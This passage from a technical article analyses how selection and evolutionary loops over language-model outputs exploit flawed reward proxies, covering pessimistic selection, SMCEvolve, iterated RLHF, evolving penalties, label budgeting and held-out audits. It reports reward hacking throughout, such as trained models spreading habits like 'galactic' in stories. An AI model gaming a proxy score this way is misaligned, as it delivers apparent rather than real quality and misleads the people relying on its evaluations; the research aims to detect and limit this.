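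Mixing can also help outside the range that the theorem covers. In the image experiment where mixing kept the class proportions roughly even, one picture in 20 was selected, so K was apparently 20 and the theorem would have required selected pictures to make up less than 5% of the training data. They made up a third, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

The proof assumes that each new model exactly reproduces its training data, so it doesn't cover a loop that edits its winners. Adding fresh programs to the parcel loop's store in every generation would do little to stop the edited winners from drifting if the new programs scored too low to become parents.

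### Discounting scores far from the base model

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. A parameter β controls how cautious it is.

1. The algorithm draws N outputs from the base model and finds a cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1.
2. It uses that expression as each output's weight. The weight is the density ratio the algorithm aims for.
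3. It draws more outputs, up to N, and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or an ordinary base-model output if it accepts none.

The next table uses invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with β = 0.1.

| Score | Share of base outputs | Weight | Share after pessimistic selection | Share after best-of-1,000 |
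|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.78 | 70% | almost 0% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 2.78 | 25% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 4.78 | 4.8% | over 99.99% |

Best-of-1,000 nearly always returns an output from the top 1% by proxy score, while the pessimistic algorithm does so 4.8% of the time, even with a million draws. The lower rate helps if those scores come from a flaw in the proxy, but it loses most of the benefit if the outputs really are better. Lowering β makes the algorithm rely more on the proxy, and at β = 0.01 it returns one of these outputs 28% of the time.

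The algorithm penalises the average density ratio because a high ratio gives more influence to errors that were rare among base outputs. It does not penalise the proxy's uncertainty about a particular output because it has no estimate of that uncertainty.

For a fixed β and a large enough N, the shortfall against a comparator is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

where ε is the proxy's error and C the average coverage coefficient, as in the bound for best-of-n. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 4, the limit is about 0.02 and the algorithm needs roughly 2,000 draws, ignoring constants. At n = 2,000, the corresponding error term for best-of-n is 0.45. More draws can't push the pessimistic algorithm's shortfall above its limit, although results that start out better than the limit can still get worse.

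The guarantee depends on coverage. With ε = 0.01, a comparator with C = 10,000 makes the limit 1, which is uninformative on a quality scale from 0 to 1. If a comparator always writes a kind of program that the base model writes once in a billion samples, its C is at least a billion. The algorithm therefore offers safe selection within the base model's effective support but no assurance about discoveries beyond it. A developer could apply it within one generation by treating revisions of the current parent as the base distribution, but would then have to measure the proxy's error on those revisions.

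The paper compared the two methods on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 8,192 draws. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

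Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The table somewhat overstates how well pessimism works, because it shows results for the best β on each task, which a developer without the answers would have to guess.

Training a model conservatively on fixed data may not prevent reward hacking when the model later adapts online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model. Theory predicted that more conservative training would reduce reward hacking, but the more conservative the training was, the more reward hacking occurred. The reward models had learned from general preference data, while the measure of true quality was accuracy on school mathematics, so the result may not hold for a proxy trained on the task itself.

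### Aiming at a stated distribution

Most program-evolving loops simply seek a higher score. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEVOLVE*, instead define the distribution that the population should end up with:

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(b·R(x)).

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution given the task, R is the score, and b sets the strength of selection. (They call it β, but a larger value means stronger selection, the opposite of what β means above.) Repeated probabilistic selection produces distributions of the same form, with b growing every round. SMCEvolve stops when b reaches a value chosen in advance.

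If scores span a range Δ, a program can be at most e^(bΔ) times as probable under the target as under the base model. For scores from 0 to 1, b = 5 limits the ratio to 148. At b = 14 the limit is 1.2 million, which is too high to keep a one-in-a-million error rare.

The system starts with several programs from the base model and raises b in steps. At each step it picks parents, favouring high scorers, and a language model proposes an edit to each. The edited program always replaces its parent if it scores higher, and replaces it with probability e^(b × change in score) if it scores lower.

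This is a simplified version of the Metropolis–Hastings rule from statistics. The full rule multiplies e^(b × change in score) by two further ratios and accepts the new program with that probability, or always accepts it if the product exceeds 1. The first ratio is the new program's probability under the base model divided by the parent's. The second is the model's chance of undoing the edit divided by its chance of making it. Jiang and colleagues set the product of these two ratios to 1 because the necessary probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

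But those ratios tie the population to the base model. Suppose the base model writes a parcel program once in 10,000 tries and a lookup table once in a million, a ratio of 0.01. The model edits the parcel program into the table 10% of the time and reverses the edit 1% of the time, a ratio of 0.1. The two ratios multiply to 0.001. If the table scores 0.1 higher and b = 5, the full rule accepts the edit about once in 600 proposals, while the simplified rule always accepts it.

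Without the ratios, the loop may have a different target. Suppose the model's edits, with no selection, would settle into a distribution q in which every edit is as frequent as its reverse. The simplified rule then has the target q(x) · e^(b·R(x)), and q can be far from p₀. The revision chains of Gurkan and colleagues suggest how far it could be, since they often settled on a few structures that depended on the wording of the request.

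Jiang and colleagues argue that the omitted ratios are often close to 1 because most edits are small, and they cite high acceptance rates as indirect support. But two of the system's four kinds of edit rewrite the whole program. And because the simplified rule leaves out the ratios, high acceptance rates show only that edits rarely lower the score by much.

Their convergence theorem assumes the ideal acceptance step and edits that explore the program space well enough. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 3/4, the population's average on any bounded statistic lies within a chosen distance of the target's average, provided the number of programs grows as one over that distance squared. Ignoring constants, their default of eight programs would give a distance of about 0.35 on a statistic between −1 and 1.

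Users also want the best program rather than the population average. Even if 192 programs were exact draws from the target with b = 5, the chance that at least one contained a given error with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model could be as high as 2.8%. Choosing the top scorer would then favour that program.

SMCEvolve had the best score on nine of ten mathematical tasks, using 128 to 192 model calls while its rivals used 200. This is good evidence that it searches efficiently. The scores don't show whether the population stayed near its stated target, and even if it did, that target would still include any error in R.

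### Labelling the current generation

Developers can collect new labels as the loop moves instead of holding it back. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs from the latest model, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons and optimise against it in the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A much larger gold reward model labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions per round.

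After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each reward model on all labels so far worked best. Using only the latest labels also gave a large improvement over the first round with the same number of labels, so part of the benefit came from labelling newer outputs rather than from having more data.

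Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Resetting to the original model before each round was most robust. A model that kept training from its previous version failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A program-evolving loop normally continues from its latest winners, so a developer who corrects the proxy should probably also return to a population from before the error spread.

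The models were small. The gold model also supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal a mistake in the gold model.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the score during training and measure quality with benchmarks that play no part in the reward. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add up to one penalty each time, and an LLM judge then checks every reply against the current list. The system drops a penalty when it no longer finds that habit in the replies.

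| Task and measure | Reward model alone | With changing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model's score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling, outside benchmark at the final step | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model's score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Creative writing, outside benchmark at the final step | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher proxy scores but worse results on both benchmarks. It also produced habits that nobody would have thought to test for. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. With changing penalties, that share grew in the same way at first, until the list included a penalty for that opening.

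This method works best for habits that spread across many replies. The proposing model sees two replies to each of 16 prompts and must find evidence in replies to at least two of those prompts. A habit found in 10% of replies would meet that condition in about 84% of checks, and one found in 1% would meet it in about 4%. A fault found in one reply in 1,000 would meet it in about one check in 2,000, so the method offers little protection against rare, serious errors.

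Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The retrained model had flaws of its own, so optimising it still led to reward hacking, and the changing penalties still improved results.

### How to spend 500 labels

Suppose the courier firm can have experts do 500 checks. It can use them all on base-model programs at generation 0, or check 50 random candidates in each of generations 0 to 9. The table gives the chance of finding at least one example of an error, assuming experts recognise it when they see it.

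| Invented error | 500 labels at generation 0 | 50 labels in each of ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| In 0.2% of candidates in every generation | 63%, before the loop starts | 10% at generation 0, 63% by the end |
| In 1% of candidates in every generation | 99%, before the loop starts | 39% at generation 0, 99% by the end |
| One in a million at first, 1% from generation 6 | 0.05% | 87% by the end |
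| One in a million at first, 20% from generation 6 | 0.05% | over 99.9% in generation 6 |

The first schedule finds ordinary errors sooner, before selection can spread them. It almost never finds the errors this argument is about, which the loop creates later. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about training on preferences. Labels tied to the current model expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons can hide, but they cover only what that model produces.

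Spreading the labels also works better in the noiseless quadratic example. With the same noise in each rating as before, 500 ratings at generation 0 are too few to detect the bend reliably. In generation 2, the winner is at about x = 3.5 and its score is about 0.63 too high. Fifty ratings of that winner measure its quality to within about 0.14, so the error is obvious four generations before quality peaks.

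Even so, 50 labels per generation are too few for a guarantee. If experts find no errors among m random revisions of the current parent, the error rate is probably below 3/m. The single-round guarantee then applies with those revisions in place of base outputs, so best-of-16 can raise the error rate to at most 48/m. For m = 50, that limit is 96%. A limit of 1% would require 4,800 labels in every generation, with no errors among them. The 500 labels at generation 0 give a limit of 9.6%, but only for the first selection.

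Experts can be much more likely to find errors that the proxy rewards if they label the highest-scoring revisions instead of a random sample. Suppose the loop writes 500 revisions, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that puts it among the 50 highest scores. Experts who check those 50 have a 99% chance of finding the error, compared with 39% if they check 50 at random. However, these labels don't measure the proxy's average accuracy, and experts will miss good programs that the proxy scores too low.

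A baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead labels the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, drawing candidates from both the current and reference policies. This reduces the labels needed where the models' errors differ, but it misses errors they all share. Early labels remain useful too. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that adding existing comparisons to newly collected ones consistently improved learning, so the firm might reasonably keep all its labels and spend more on labeling generation 0 than any later generation.

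### Keeping an evaluator out of the loop

A second evaluator can audit the winners if the loop never selects on its scores. For the courier firm, this evaluator could use a set of delivery days that the harness doesn't use. The re-execution audit of evolved programs worked similarly, since it ran after the searches had finished.

The audit loses some of its independence once its verdicts affect the search. If the firm audits ten winners and keeps the one with the best audit score, it has applied best-of-10 selection to the audit. Yes-or-no verdicts also give the search information. Suppose a bad program has a one in 10,000 chance of passing a randomly chosen set of held-out days. If ten verdicts from the same set steer the loop, they can lead it to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final programs. The chance of ending with a bad program that passes can therefore reach about 10%.

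Even using an audit only to choose when to stop makes it a less independent check. With changing penalties, Baldo and colleagues' best counselling checkpoint scored 3.92 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.80 at the final step. The 3.92 partly reflects luck because it is the highest of several checkpoints' scores on that benchmark. The final-step score is the fairer measure because that checkpoint wasn't chosen using the benchmark.

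The firm can keep one set of days for steering and another for a single final test, or collect new days after each important decision. New days protect against programs that passed by chance, but they don't help if every set has the same gap, such as having no parcels too heavy for the smaller vans. A second LLM judge can also share the first one's gap, as when GPT-4.1 rewarded the strategy that a model had learned against other judges. The firm would learn more from an audit that works differently from the harness, such as having an engineer load the vans according to the winning plan.
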